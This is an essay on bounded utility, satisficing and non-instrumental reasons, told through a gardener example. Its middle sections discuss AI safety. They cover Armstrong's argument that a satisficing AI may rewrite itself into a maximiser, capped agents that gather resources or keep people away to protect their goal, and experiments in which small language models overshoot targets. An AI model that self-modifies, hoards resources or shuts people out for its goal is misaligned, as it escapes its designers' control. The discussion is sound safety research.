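The last step of the proof relies on countable additivity, a rule for adding the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events. Savage's theory guarantees only finite additivity, the same rule for finitely many events. Savage knew of no argument for requiring countable additivity, according to *On rereading Savage* (2021). He also treated every set of states as an event with a probability. Wakker (1993), in *Clarification of some mathematical misunderstandings about Savage's foundations of statistics, 1954*, points out that the probabilities then cannot be countably additive if one accepts the continuum hypothesis, a well-known assumption in set theory.

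A fair lottery over all the positive whole numbers is possible under finite additivity but not under countable additivity. Under countable additivity, the probabilities would add up to infinity if each number had the same positive probability, and to zero if each had probability zero. Under finite additivity, each number can have probability zero even though the probability that some number comes up is 1. The even numbers together have probability 1/2.

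Suppose the second gardener has no trees and is offered two versions of this lottery. The plain version gives her as many trees as the number drawn. The generous version gives her one more, so it is better whatever number comes up. The number is certain to be greater than any number named in advance, so the expected utility of the plain version is at least 1 − 2^(−N) for every N, and is therefore exactly 1. The expected utility of the generous version is also exactly 1. The two versions tie at the upper limit of her utility function, although the generous one is better in every state and no outcome of either reaches the limit.

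This is a variation on an example from Wakker (1993), in *Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance*. In the original, as Stinchcombe (1997) reports in *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities*, one act pays 1/n when the number n comes up and the other pays 1/(n + 1). The first pays more in every state, but for any positive amount named in advance, both payments are certain to be smaller. Both acts therefore have the same expected utility as receiving nothing. An agent who satisfies all of Savage's axioms can thus be willing to exchange the better act for the worse one, though she will never strictly prefer an act that is worse in every state. Wakker shows that such cases arise whenever the possible utilities include a whole interval and the probabilities are, loosely speaking, constructive.

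Savage's seventh axiom, which Fishburn's proof relied on, also requires this indifference. The second gardener prefers each version of the lottery to any fixed number of trees, so she must like each version at least as much as the other. This time no contradiction follows, because the extra tree is certain to add less utility than any positive amount.

For this reason, Stinchcombe argues that the better act is not much better. He suggests that the original list of states is incomplete, and shows how to add states so that the probabilities become countably additive. In the enlarged model, the two acts have equal results with probability 1, which explains why they tie. In the gardener's lottery, the added states are those in which the number drawn is larger than every ordinary number. This will not satisfy someone who insists that the lottery can only produce ordinary numbers, because the generous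 version then gives the gardener a whole extra tree every time.

The forum post *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts EU Maxima*, which presents joint work with Jingni Yang, argues that these ties are unavoidable in Savage's original framework. If the outcomes form an interval and the agent ranks every possible act, then some act must tie with another that is never worse and is better throughout an event of positive probability. The proof assumes the axiom of constructibility, from set theory. The author accepts that the result no longer applies if one restricts the events and requires countable additivity.

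*Savage for dummies and experts* (Abdellaoui and Wakker, 2020) states a condition on preferences that guarantees countable additivity. It concerns a bet on a sequence of events that shrink to nothing, such as "the number is above 10", then "the number is above 11", and so on. For any act the agent prefers to losing for certain, the bet must eventually become worse than that act. In the lottery over all whole numbers, each of these events has a probability of 1, so the bet never gets worse, and an agent who meets the condition cannot believe in such a lottery.

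The exception does not affect the first gardener, even if her probabilities are only finitely additive. Her utility function has just eleven possible scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so any outcome below the maximum falls short by at least 0.1. If an option had a positive probability of leaving her with fewer than ten trees, its expected utility would be below 1 by at least a tenth of that probability. So when thanking her neighbour and saying nothing both have an expected utility of 1, she can be certain of having her ten trees whichever she does.

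## Why an agent with a capped goal usually keeps acting

A gardener who wants only ten trees still has a reason to check on them after a storm, even if all ten are alive, because she can't be sure they survived. A much smaller doubt can also give her a reason to check.

### What another inspection is worth

Suppose the gardener is 99% sure that all ten trees are alive, and that otherwise nine are. Her expected utility is

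0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.999

She can inspect the trees, and she has spare saplings to replace any dead ones. An inspection finds a dead tree nine times out of ten. If she makes one, the chance that she is left with nine trees falls from 1% to 0.1%, and her expected utility rises to

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.9999

If she plans a second inspection, which is just as likely to find a tree that the first one missed, the figure becomes 0.99999. With n inspections it is

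1 − 10^(−(n+3))

Each inspection is worth a tenth as much as the one before, but is still worth something. If inspections use up nothing she values, she should always make another. The gains soon become tiny, but she wants nothing else that could outweigh them. Her boredom and sore back don't count, since her utility function includes only trees.

The checking can end if it puts the trees at risk. Suppose each inspection has a 1 in 100,000 chance of damaging the roots of a tree she could not replace, which lowers her expected utility by 0.000001. The third inspection is worth 0.000009, so she should still make it, but the fourth is worth only 0.0000009, so she stops after three. She is still slightly below her ceiling and would start again if she found a less damaging way to inspect them.

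### Machines that recount their paperclips

Soares (2017) makes the same point about artificial agents in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, using the task of filling a cauldron with water. A full cauldron cannot get any fuller, but a machine that maximises the probability that the cauldron is full may still have reason to act. If it puts that probability at 99.9% and has resources to spare, it can use them to measure the water again, fetch more in case of a leak, or keep away anyone who might tip the cauldron over.

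The usual example in this literature is a machine that makes paperclips. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong remarks that such a machine with bounded utility may "obsessively count the ones it has already". If the machine can make up any shortage it finds, recounting can raise its expected utility for the same reason that inspecting the trees raises the gardener's.

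A cap makes some extreme measures less attractive. Suppose the gardener's expected utility is 0.9999, and she could remove her last doubts by building a high wall around the garden. If the building work has a 1% chance of killing a tree for good, the wall would lower her expected utility to 0.999, so she should not build it. But if the wall puts no tree at risk, the capped gardener should build it, however much trouble it is or annoyance it causes the neighbours.

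### Capping the outcome or capping the expectation

One way to stop the recounting is to put the cap somewhere else. Armstrong imagines an agent with a target of 9 paperclips, which is content once it is 90% sure that it has built ten. If it otherwise has none, the expected number is 0.9 × 10 = 9, which meets the target. A commenter on his post points out that this differs from the usual capped utility function. The usual function caps each outcome and then takes the average:

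E[min(paperclips, 9)]

Armstrong's agent takes the average first and then applies the cap:

min(E[paperclips], 9)

The order makes a large difference, as three options show. The last is the commenter's own example.

| Option | Score if outcomes are capped | Score if the expectation is capped |
|---|---|---|
| 9 paperclips for certain | 9 | 9 |
| 90% chance of 10, otherwise none | 8.1 | 9 |
| 1 in 10^100 chance of 10^101, otherwise none | almost 0 | 9 |

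With a 90% chance of ten paperclips, the agent with capped outcomes scores 8.1 and keeps working, while the agent with a capped expectation already has its 9 and can stop. But the second agent would rate the last gamble just as highly, even though that gamble would almost certainly leave it with nothing. It can stop while the result is uncertain because its rule ignores uncertainty once the average is high enough.

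An agent with a capped expectation also violates expected-utility theory. It is indifferent between nine paperclips for certain and twenty for certain, since both score 9. Now suppose it gets the paperclips only if a coin lands heads. The expected numbers are 4.5 and 10, which score 4.5 and 9, so it prefers the chance of twenty. Adding the same outcome to both options, no paperclips on tails, has turned a tie into a preference. This violates separability, and no utility function over numbers of paperclips can produce it. The agent can therefore be content without being at the ceiling in the sense that matters for the gardener.

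### Whether a satisficer stays content

Armstrong calls such an agent a satisficer, meaning it accepts any option whose expected utility reaches its target, whereas a maximiser always takes an option with the highest expected utility. He argues that a satisficer able to alter its own program may turn itself into a maximiser, so satisficers may not be safer to build.

Armstrong starts from the fact that a maximiser always chooses an option with at least as much expected utility as a satisficer would choose in its place, and sometimes more. A satisficer will therefore expect at least as much utility if a maximiser takes over its task. Suppose the satisficer could reach its target through a complicated plan. If altering its own program is simple, it can reach the target more easily by becoming a maximiser and leaving the plan to its new self. Armstrong concludes that, unless its designers exclude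 such moves very carefully, we should assume a satisficer is as likely to be dangerous as a maximiser.

Several commenters objected that a satisficer already at its target has no reason to change. One reply was that becoming a maximiser would itself meet the target, whereas staying a satisficer might not. Another commenter answered that a satisficer below its target could make a maximiser's decisions without rewriting itself.

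A commenter called BruceyB then described a case in which rewriting does help. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses those, she gets 10. Sally knows she would accept the 9, because they meet her target, so her expected total is 8.5, which is below the target. If she became a maximiser before the toss, she would hold out for the 10, and her expected total would be 9, which meets it.

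The example depends on Sally capping the expectation rather than the outcome. If ten paperclips were worth no more to her than nine, her expected score would be 8.5 either way, and she would gain nothing by changing. It also depends on her making each decision when it arises. If she could settle on a whole strategy before the toss and keep to it, she could plan to refuse the 9 and would not need to rewrite herself. Armstrong accepts this, but adds that such an agent would behave like a maximiser anyway in many situations. That is true when only the best strategy reaches the target, as in Sally's case. If her target had been 8.5, she could have stayed as she was. The argument shows that a satisficer may become a maximiser when its target is hard to reach, which is a weaker claim than the title of Armstrong's post suggests.

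Another critic thinks Armstrong should have put the agent's contentment in its utility function. If an agent is really satisfied with nine paperclips, the function should give no extra utility for more, and the agent then has no wish to get them. Armstrong replies that this describes a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and the two agree that their dispute is mainly about the word "satisficer". But an agent whose utility is capped will keep recounting its paperclips, so the critic's proposal does not make it stop acting.

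### When the target leaves too much open

A more basic difficulty is that a satisficer's target barely constrains what it will do. Suppose a satisficing gardener needs an expected utility of only 0.9, and her ten trees are almost certainly safe. She can sit in the shade, inspect the trees all night or build a fortress around them, because all three plans meet the target. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, someone points out that maximisers can also face ties. The reply is that maximisers rarely face exact ties in the real world, while satisficers face them far more often.

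Armstrong (2017) explains in *Agents that don't become maximisers* that this matters for safety because a satisficer's rule allows the extreme plans people hoped it would prevent. If any plan meets the target, the plan with the highest expected utility does too. He therefore considers an agent that must keep its expected utility within a range, so that too much is as bad as too little.

Such an agent can behave in ways that no maximiser would. In Armstrong's example, three actions give utilities of 0, 5 and 10, and the agent wants its expected utility to lie between 4 and 6. One action is removed at random, and the agent chooses between the other two. Always taking the higher utility gives an expected utility of about 8.3, and always taking the lower gives about 1.7, so neither policy works. But the agent can achieve exactly 5 by choosing 5 over 0, 10 over 5, and 0 over 10. These choices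 are circular, so no utility function for the three actions could explain them.

A commenter worried that this agent would still gather resources without limit to raise the probability of staying in its range from 99.9% to 99.999%. Armstrong answers that the range applies to expected utility. If the range is 0.8 to 1, a plan with a 90% chance of utility 1 and a 10% chance of utility 0 has an expected utility of 0.9, which is already in the range, so the agent does not need to improve its odds. But it could still carry out an extreme plan if it added enough deliberate inefficiency to bring its expected utility back into the range. Armstrong admits that in this respect the design is not really better than a satisficer.

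The agent may also have a reason to avoid learning things. Armstrong compares it to someone who wants her confidence in a claim to be between 0.4 and 0.6, and who could find out whether it is true by watching a videotape. If her confidence is already in that range, she should not watch the tape. The gardener with ten trees has the opposite incentive, because she always does at least as well by looking.

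### Aspirations instead of maxima

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) turn the idea of a target range into a working algorithm. Their agent has no utility function to maximise. Its user chooses some quantities that matter for the task and a set of acceptable expected totals, called an aspiration, and the agent tries to bring the expected totals into that set. For example, a shopper might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each.

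In rough outline, an agent whose goal concerns a single quantity first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve from each situation it might reach. At each step, it freely picks a candidate action. If that action would make the expected total too high, the agent chooses at random between it and an action that lowers the total, with probabilities that make the expected total match its aspiration. It then sets a new, achievable aspiration for the situation it reaches. Dima and colleagues prove that the agent will meet its original aspiration in expectation if that aspiration is achievable and the agent's model of its environment is correct.

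This guarantee covers only the average. Suppose a gardening machine must make the expected number of trees equal ten, and it can order a delivery of either eight or fourteen. If it orders fourteen with probability 1/3 and eight otherwise, the average is exactly ten, but it never receives ten trees. Dima and colleagues therefore suggest preferring actions that keep the variation in the total small.

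Because many courses of action can meet the same aspiration, the agent can use other criteria to choose among them. One is to avoid situations from which it could make the future very unpredictable. Another is to stay close to a default way of acting, such as one learned from watching people. Dima and colleagues advise against maximising these criteria, because that could bring back the extreme behaviour they want to prevent. They suggest using the criteria as weights in a random choice.

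The design can also rule out maximisation where a satisficer would allow it. An agent that aspires to at least a certain total starts out as a kind of satisficer, but its aspirations tend to shrink as it proceeds and may come to exclude the highest total still available. This answers the fortress problem better than a bare target does, but the preference for modest plans comes from the added criteria, which the designers have to supply.

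### Language models with targets they can overshoot

Most of these arguments concern idealised agents. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can pursue things it is possible to have too much of. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini simple tasks lasting 100 steps and ran each task ten times. In one task, the model had to keep a bodily quantity near a target by deciding how much to eat at each step, while random changes pushed the quantity up or down. The model's reward at each step was lower if the quantity had moved too far from the target in either direction.

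Both models mostly managed this with one quantity but had trouble with two. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to their targets of 100 for about forty steps, then began consuming too much of one resource and finished 227 above the target. In another, it increased its consumption of one resource by five units at almost every step and was consuming 325 units by step 99. That quantity finished 10,978 above its target, while the other finished only 3 above.

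A further task let the models divide up to ten units per step between two resources. Each additional unit of a resource brought less reward than the one before, so the models did best by keeping the totals balanced. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units into one resource from step 11 onwards and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. The models performed better when told explicitly that balance was beneficial, but even then GPT-4o mini finished one run with 125 of one resource and 1,105 of the other.

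A capped maximiser that recounts its paperclips is raising its expected score, whereas GPT-4o mini in these runs lowered its reward each time it overshot further. Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer several possible explanations, including that the models may have copied the pattern of their own recent actions or fallen back on a habit of maximising one thing. The tests do not show which is right. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that some runs succeeded to the end, but a model that began to fail usually did not recover. They chose the published examples to illustrate kinds of failure and gave no overall failure rates. Both models are small and date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. They do show that telling a model about a limit and rewarding it for respecting that limit does not guarantee that it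 will stop there.

### Why the extra activity is instrumental

The gardener's utility function explains her inspections entirely as means, though they may look like devotion to her trees for their own sake. If she ran out of saplings and could do nothing for a dying tree, an inspection would leave her expected utility at 0.999, because the possible good and bad news average out to what she already expected. She would then have no reason to look. The same is true of a machine that could not replace a missing paperclip.

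An agent's continued work towards a capped goal is therefore not evidence for or against its having non-instrumental reasons, since its remaining doubts are enough to explain the work. To find out whether the gardener has such a reason, we have to consider an act that cannot make her trees any safer, such as thanking the neighbour.

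## Which reasons remain when no result can be improved

The gardener is now certain of her ten trees, and thanking her neighbour can't make them any safer. She may still have a reason to thank him, if that reason doesn't depend on what thanking him would cause. We can test this by supposing that thanking him would change nothing afterwards and asking whether anything still counts in favour of it.

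### Holding every result fixed

Thanking people usually pleases them and makes them more likely to help again, and the person who thanks them may enjoy it or look good in front of others. These effects are not part of the gardener's utility function, but each could still be a reason to thank someone, so the test has to remove them. Suppose the neighbour is about to move abroad, has a poor memory, and is too busy packing to be pleased. Nobody else is listening, and the gardener will feel the same afterwards whether or not she thanks him. If his help still counts in favour of thanking him, it is a non-instrumental reason to do so.

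The test works only if a "result" is something the act causes. If she thanks him, it becomes true that someone has thanked him, which would have been false if she had kept quiet. But her thanks constitute that fact rather than cause it. If such facts counted as results, nobody could hold all results fixed, because doing one act instead of another always changes at least which act took place.

Gratitude seems to remain a reason for action even when no result can be improved. The neighbour's past help is just as much a reason for the gardener to give thanks if the future will be the same either way. Gratitude also gives her only a limited amount to do. Once she has thanked her neighbour properly, she doesn't need to keep doing it, whereas a machine that recounts its paperclips can always become a little more certain of the total.

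Whether a promise still gives her a reason to act depends on what she promised. Suppose she promised a friend, who has since died, that she would read a poem under the tallest tree each spring, and nobody else knows about it. If she still has a reason to read the poem, it comes from having made the promise, not from any result of the reading. Someone who thinks promises bind only because other people rely on them will deny that she has this reason. But if she had promised to keep the tallest tree alive, the promise would give her nothing to do once the tree was certain to survive.

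Philosophers also distinguish promoting a value from honouring it. A person promotes privacy by increasing the amount of it in the world, and honours it by respecting it in her own conduct. These can conflict, as when a postman can expose a gang that reads hundreds of people's letters only by opening one himself. If he cares only about promoting privacy, he should open it, whereas someone who honours privacy may refuse. Now suppose the neighbour has left his diary in the gardener's shed, and she could read it without his finding out and with no other consequences. Many people would say she still has a reason to leave it closed, and reading it would be a mistake. If they are right, two options can tie in her utility function even though she has a requiring reason against one of them.

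Expressing an attitude usually gives a weaker kind of reason. Someone listening to a recording of yesterday's match may cheer when her team scores, though the match is over and she is alone. Her gladness makes the cheering intelligible, but sitting quietly would not be a mistake, so her reason to cheer looks like a permitting reason.

People also do some things for their own sake. In *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, Piper describes a woman who does not return insults. She wants to behave with dignity, but she also holds back because that is the most natural and acceptable way for her to act, and she values doing so apart from any effect she intends. Piper also mentions a swimmer who comes to value swimming itself, aside from its health benefits or her competitive goals. The test is harder to apply to the swimmer than to the gardener, because her enjoyment may be part of the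 swimming rather than a separate effect. If so, we can hold her later health and mood fixed, but not her enjoyment. A reason that remains is non-instrumental, though it may still be based on pleasure.

### Reasons that need a result still to be won

If a reason disappears when the results are fixed, it is tempting to conclude that it was instrumental. An argument by Martin Sandbu (2007), in *Valuing Processes*, suggests that this conclusion can be wrong. Economists conventionally assume that people care only about outcomes and not about the processes that lead to them. Sandbu drops this assumption and distinguishes three ways of valuing a process:

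- *Instrumental* valuation: the process is valuable because of the value of what it brings about.
- *Independent* valuation: the process has value in itself, whatever it brings about.
- *Dependent non-instrumental* valuation: the process would have no value without its instrumental function, but its value comes from something else.

Sandbu explains the last of these by symbolic and evidential relations between processes and outcomes. An attempted rescue could be an example. A man jumps into a river to save a child, but a woman on the bank reaches her first with a rope. Most people would think his attempt had some worth even though it saved nobody, perhaps because it showed how much the child's life mattered to him. It could show this only because jumping in was a way to save her, and jumping into an empty river would not have shown it. The worth of his attempt therefore depends on its being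 a means to save her, but does not come from a successful rescue.

This kind of value can disappear when an agent's utility reaches its maximum. Suppose the gardener sits up all night with a hose during a drought. If the trees are at risk, her vigil shows her devotion to them, which may have value beyond any good the water does. If she is certain they are safe, she can only act out a devotion they do not need. She then loses this non-instrumental reason at the same time as her instrumental reason to protect the trees. She may have both reasons while a little doubt remains, but a vigil against a one-in-a-billion risk looks more like anxiety than devotion, so its value probably shrinks as the risk does.

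Gratitude also depends on someone's having tried to achieve something. If the neighbour had not at least tried to help with the trees, there would be nothing to thank him for. But he has already tried, and that remains true now that the trees are safe. When no result can be improved, a non-instrumental reason therefore no longer applies if it depends on a result that someone still has to achieve, but it can still apply if it depends only on the past.

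Tenen would resist Sandbu's third category. He assumes that people value things either for their own sake or for the sake of something else, and that no other kind of valuing is equally general, though he acknowledges that this is controversial. He allows that valuing something for its own sake can be conditional. People may cherish an heirloom for its own sake, but only because it belonged to a relative. A cyclist may appreciate a bicycle for its own sake because of the sleek design that makes it fast. On this view, people could value a rescue attempt for its own sake, provided somebody needs rescuing. For an agent whose utility is already at its maximum, the two classifications lead to the same answer, because the value disappears when the condition no longer holds.

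### Acting for the sake of a value

In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Kurt Sylvan argues that we can and should do without suiting means to ends, which many philosophers consider a central part of practical rationality. He defines instrumental reasoning narrowly, as reasoning from an intention to bring something about and a belief that some act would help to an intention to do that act in order to bring the thing about. For example, someone who intends to bring about peace and believes that disarmament would help may decide to pursue disarmament.

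Sylvan argues that much practical reasoning does not have this form. Suppose someone intends to respect a housemate's privacy, considers what that involves now, and decides to knock on his door and wait until he says she can come in. Knocking is part of what respecting his privacy consists in on this occasion, not a cause of it. One could say she is using a "constitutive means" to produce a situation in which his privacy is intact. Sylvan accepts this as a model of what she does but not as a description of how she reasons, since she simply intends to respect his privacy.

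He makes a similar point with a scarf from a friend. He rarely wears it and has warmer ones, so he does not value it as a means of keeping warm. He values it as a token of the friendship, so its value to him is derivative rather than ultimate, even though it is not instrumental.

Sylvan proposes replacing the relation "in order to", which connects an act to an end, with "for the sake of", which connects an act to a value. We should respect some values as well as, or instead of, promoting them. On this view, the gardener could thank her neighbour for the sake of their friendship without trying to produce anything. Once her trees were certain to survive, she could no longer act for their sake by making them safer, but she might still be able to act for their sake in other ways.

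The proposal is less convincing for the sapling she planted last year. She may have planted it for the sake of her garden, but she could also have written a song for the garden's sake. She chose planting because it was likely to give her a tenth tree. Sylvan thinks the internal structure of the values can take over the role of means and ends, so he would have to explain her choice by that structure.

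The gardener's case requires only the weaker claim that a person can treat a value as something to respect and work out what to do from that. Sylvan points out that this claim is compatible with consequentialism, the view that results determine which acts are right. A consequentialist can say that people who reason this way are mistaken, or that they are right to do so only because it leads to good results. So even if the gardener can think of her thanks as a form of respect, it doesn't follow that she has a reason to give them.

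### Whether every reason is a reason to promote something

The opposing view is that a consideration favours an act only if the act would promote something. Piper quotes the philosopher Richard Brandt saying something close to this: "For the most part, acts are important to us because of their consequences." The phrase "for the most part" leaves room for exceptions. Someone who allows none has to explain why the gardener seems to have a reason to thank her neighbour even when doing so would promote nothing.

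One explanation is that we have overlooked a result, since thanking him keeps up a habit that will do some good in future. Most thanks probably have this effect. But if we suppose that she will die tonight, and she still seems to have a reason to thank him, her future habits cannot be the whole explanation.

Another explanation is that it is good for the neighbour to have been thanked, and that she promotes this by thanking him. Her thanks are then part of the outcome itself, so she was not at her ceiling after all. This explanation also makes the opposing view hard to refute, because for any act someone has a reason to perform, we can describe a state of affairs in which she performs it.

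Promoting gratitude still differs from honouring it. Suppose that snubbing her neighbour would shock two onlookers into thanking their own neighbours. If the gardener's aim is to promote gratitude, she should snub him. A defender of promotion can avoid this by saying that each person should promote only her own expressions of gratitude. But then the gardener should snub him if this would lead her to thank two other people tomorrow. The defender can exclude this too, by saying that she should promote only her thanking this man now. Promoting gratitude then differs little in practice from honouring it.

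A defender of promotion could instead deny that she has any reason to thank him. People learn to say thank you in situations where it does some good, and the sense that they ought to may persist when they imagine a case where it does none, just as a fear of heights can persist behind thick glass. This reply is harder to dismiss, because we have little experience of acts with no results and may not manage to imagine one. But explaining where a conviction came from does not show that it is false, and our conviction that results matter also came from somewhere.

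Experiments can show whether people act when the results are fixed, and provide some evidence about why, but they cannot establish whether people have a normative reason to do so.

### Giving when the charity gains nothing

Economists who study charitable giving often use a model by James Andreoni, in which a donor's utility can depend on three amounts:

u(x, G, g)

Here x is the money she keeps, G is the total the charity receives from everyone, and g is her own gift. A pure altruist cares about x and G. She values g only as a way to raise G, so if G is fixed, she should give nothing. What Andreoni calls a pure egoist cares about x and g but not about G. The benefit she gets from the act of giving is called "warm glow".

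Crumpler and Grossman (2008), in *An experimental test of warm glow giving*, tested this by fixing the total the charity would receive. Each participant chose one of ten charities to receive $10 from the experimenters. The participant then received $10 and could give any part of it to the charity, but the experimenters reduced their own contribution by the same amount. If she gave $2, the charity received $2 from her and $8 from them. The experimenters stated plainly in the instructions that the charity would receive exactly $10. In the last of the six sessions, both sums were $15.

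Of the 144 students who made a decision, 102 later showed that they understood this rule. Crumpler and Grossman found that 57% of these students gave something and the average gift, counting those who gave nothing, was 21% of the money they received. In similar experiments where gifts did raise the charity's total, people gave between 30% and 49% on average. Crumpler and Grossman infer that warm glow accounts for a substantial share of giving, at least in the laboratory. The comparison is rough, since the other experiments had different participants and procedures.

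Some participants may have given only because they misunderstood the rule. A pure altruist who understood it would have given nothing, so a misunderstanding could lead only to giving too much. From the third session on, the experimenters added a quiz about the rule just before the decision. Among the students who understood the rule, the share who gave fell from 77% in the first two sessions to 51% in the later ones. This suggests that confusion had inflated the earlier figure, or that the quiz made some students think they were supposed to give nothing. But about half still gave, and the average gift did not fall.

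The design also leaves some results that a gift could change. Every dollar a student gave saved the experimenters a dollar, so she may have wanted to help them. She may also have given because she thought they wanted her to, which psychologists call an experimenter demand effect. Crumpler and Grossman acknowledge both possibilities. *An Experimental Investigation of Intrinsic Motivations for Giving* (2011) reuses their design and adds a treatment in which the experimenters are the recipients, to measure how generous people feel towards them.

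*Warm Glow, Scope and Parochialism* (2026), a registered trial led by a researcher at the University of Hamburg, takes the question outside the laboratory. It concerns donations made after a referendum on a climate law, when they can no longer affect the vote. To separate warm glow from concern for social image, it compares anonymous donors with donors who can choose public recognition. It holds fewer results fixed than the laboratory design, because the money can still help the organisation that receives it.

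### Decisions that may never take effect

Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values*, used a different method. They varied the probability that a person's decision would take effect. Suppose someone has 10 francs and decides to give d of them to a charity. With probability p, the experimenters carry out her decision. Otherwise they ignore it, and the charity gets an amount k that they fixed in advance. If she cares only about who ends up with what, her expected utility is

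p × u(10 − d, d) + (1 − p) × u(10 − k, k)

The second part does not contain d, so her decision cannot affect it. The best d maximises u(10 − d, d) and is the same for every p above zero. A pure consequentialist will therefore give the same amount whether her decision is certain to count or has a 1% chance of counting. Chen and Schonger prove this without assuming expected-utility theory. They assume only that she ranks all gambles consistently, and that she prefers one gamble to another if it gives her a better chance of doing well by her own standards. The result therefore applies to many people with the preferences in Allais's puzzle.

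A pure rule-follower also gives the same amount however likely her decision is to count. She first identifies the decisions that best fulfil her duty, and considers consequences only to choose among them. Her duty concerns what she decides, so this probability does not affect it.

Someone who weighs both kinds of consideration against each other will usually change her decision. Suppose she values each franc she keeps at 1, and also attaches a value of 2√d to deciding to give d, whether or not the decision takes effect. The part of her expected utility that depends on d is then

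p × (10 − d) + 2√d

This is highest when d = 1/p². She gives 1 franc if her decision is certain to count, 4 if it has a 1 in 2 chance of counting, and 9 if it has a 1 in 3 chance. A lower probability reduces the expected cost of a generous decision but not the value she attaches to making it.

The gardener at her ceiling is like someone for whom p is zero. When p is zero, a pure consequentialist has no reason to choose any particular d, so her motives can't be inferred from her choice. Chen and Schonger kept p above zero, which gave a pure consequentialist a reason to choose the amount she would want the charity to receive.

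In a laboratory study in Zurich, 264 people wrote down how much of their money to give to Doctors Without Borders and sealed the decision in an envelope. Most had 20 francs to divide. A wheel spun in public determined which envelopes the experimenters opened and which they shredded unread. Each participant knew in advance whether the chance of their envelope being opened was 15/16 or 3/16. The experimenters opened 71 envelopes.

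| If the envelope is shredded | 15/16 chance of opening | 3/16 chance of opening |
|---|---|---|
| The charity gets nothing | 28% | 40% |
| The charity gets everything | 20% | 34% |

Overall, the average rose from 25% to 38% when the decision was less likely to count. The evidence is weak, with only 71 decisions, and the difference was significant only at the 10% level in the main analysis. In a larger online study, 902 participants could share 50 cents with the Red Cross. They donated an average of 18% when the decision was certain to count and 27% when it had a 1% chance of counting. This effect was significant at the 5% level but small compared with the variation between people.

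The two rows of the table help rule out the explanation that people wanted the charity to have a fair expected income. If they did, those with a low chance of opening should have given more when the charity would otherwise get nothing, but less when it would otherwise get everything. They gave more in both cases. People might also think less carefully about a decision that probably won't count, and give generously out of habit. But Chen and Schonger found that laboratory participants spent about the same time on the decision whatever its chance of taking effect.

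A wish to please the experimenters also explains the laboratory result poorly. The experimenters saw a participant's decision only if they opened her envelope, so a low chance of opening made the decision less useful for impressing them. They saw every decision in the online study, so this explanation is harder to rule out there.

Self-image is a more serious rival explanation. A participant knows what she wrote even if a machine shreds it, and she may want to think of herself as generous. When her decision will probably not count, the expected cost of a generous choice is lower, so she should give more, just as she would if she were acting partly from duty. Chen and Schonger distinguish self-image from duty conceptually, partly because economists often model self-image as an investment with later consequences, but they cannot separate the two motives with their experiments.

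Crumpler and Grossman's result raises the same difficulty. *Mixed Feelings* (Konow 2006) defines warm glow as a good feeling from giving. If people gave to get this feeling, their gifts were a means to a result, so neither experiment held every result fixed. But they may have felt good about giving because they already thought it worth doing, just as the gardener may be pleased to thank her neighbour without doing it for the pleasure.

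## How to write a non-instrumental reason into a utility function

Suppose the gardener has a reason to thank her neighbour that doesn't depend on any result of thanking him. Her two options, thanking him and saying nothing, either differ in expected utility or tie. If they differ, the lower one is below the highest possible expected utility, so she was not at her ceiling. If they tie, expected-utility theory treats her as indifferent. So when an agent is at her ceiling, her utility function never favours one of her options over another.

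This follows almost directly from the definition of the ceiling, but it means we cannot add gratitude to the gardener's utility function and still say that she has nothing left to gain. It leaves open whether she has a reason that her expected utilities do not reflect.

If we do add gratitude, the extra utility may be a constitutive contribution, one that doesn't depend on anything her thanks would cause. If thanking scores 0.05 more than silence, the difference might represent a friendship that her thanks would strengthen or the value of the thanks themselves. We can tell which only by holding every result fixed and checking whether the difference remains.

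Giving cheering a higher utility than silence also makes silence a mistake, since the theory requires choosing the option with higher utility. That is right for a reason that requires an action, but not for one that only permits it. The fan who cheers alone at yesterday's match would not have gone wrong by sitting quietly, but any utility we add for cheering implies that he would have.

### Describing the act as part of the outcome

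Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argues that people's preferences can depend on the process of choice, including who chooses. In his example, a guest at a garden party hopes to get the most comfortable chair but is unwilling to hurry over and take it. If the host leads her to it, she sits down gladly. Sen calls the result alone, that she has the chair, a culmination outcome. A comprehensive outcome also includes how the result came about. Taking the chair and receiving it from the host are therefore different comprehensive outcomes, and she can prefer one to the other.

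We can describe the gardener's outcomes in the same way, by recording whether she thanked her neighbour as well as how many trees she has. Her new utility function might be

v = 0.95 × min(trees, 10)/10 + 0.05 if she has thanked him

| Trees | She has thanked him | She has not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 9 | 0.905 | 0.855 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0 |

With ten safe trees, she now scores 1 if she thanks him and 0.95 if she doesn't, so she should thank him. Afterwards she really is at the top of her scale, and thanking him again would add nothing.

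The new function also determines how much she should risk to thank him. Suppose he is about to drive away, and to catch him she must turn her back on a goat that may kill one of her trees. If the goat kills a tree with probability q, thanking him has an expected utility of 1 − 0.095q. This is higher than 0.95 if q is below 10/19, or about 0.53. She should not thank him if she is certain to lose a tree by doing so, because nine trees and thanks score only 0.905.

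The number 0.05 was chosen for the example, but one could derive such a number from her preferences. If she is indifferent about thanking him when the risk to one tree is q, and each of her ten trees matters equally, the weight of her thanks is q/(10 + q). A gardener who would accept at most a 10% risk gives her thanks a weight of about 0.01.

People treat their past commitments to others as relevant even when those commitments do not affect future returns, and the comprehensive description can accommodate this. The neighbour has helped whatever the gardener does, so his help alone cannot make one option better, but she can still decide whether it goes unthanked. Someone might object that a rational agent should look only at what her choice can still affect. Economists apply this rule to sunk costs, which are costs that nobody can recover. On this view, a person who has bought a concert ticket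 and would now rather stay at home should stay at home. Nozick (1991), in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, accepts that the rule may be right for maximising profits but rejects it as a general principle because of how people treat their past commitments to others.
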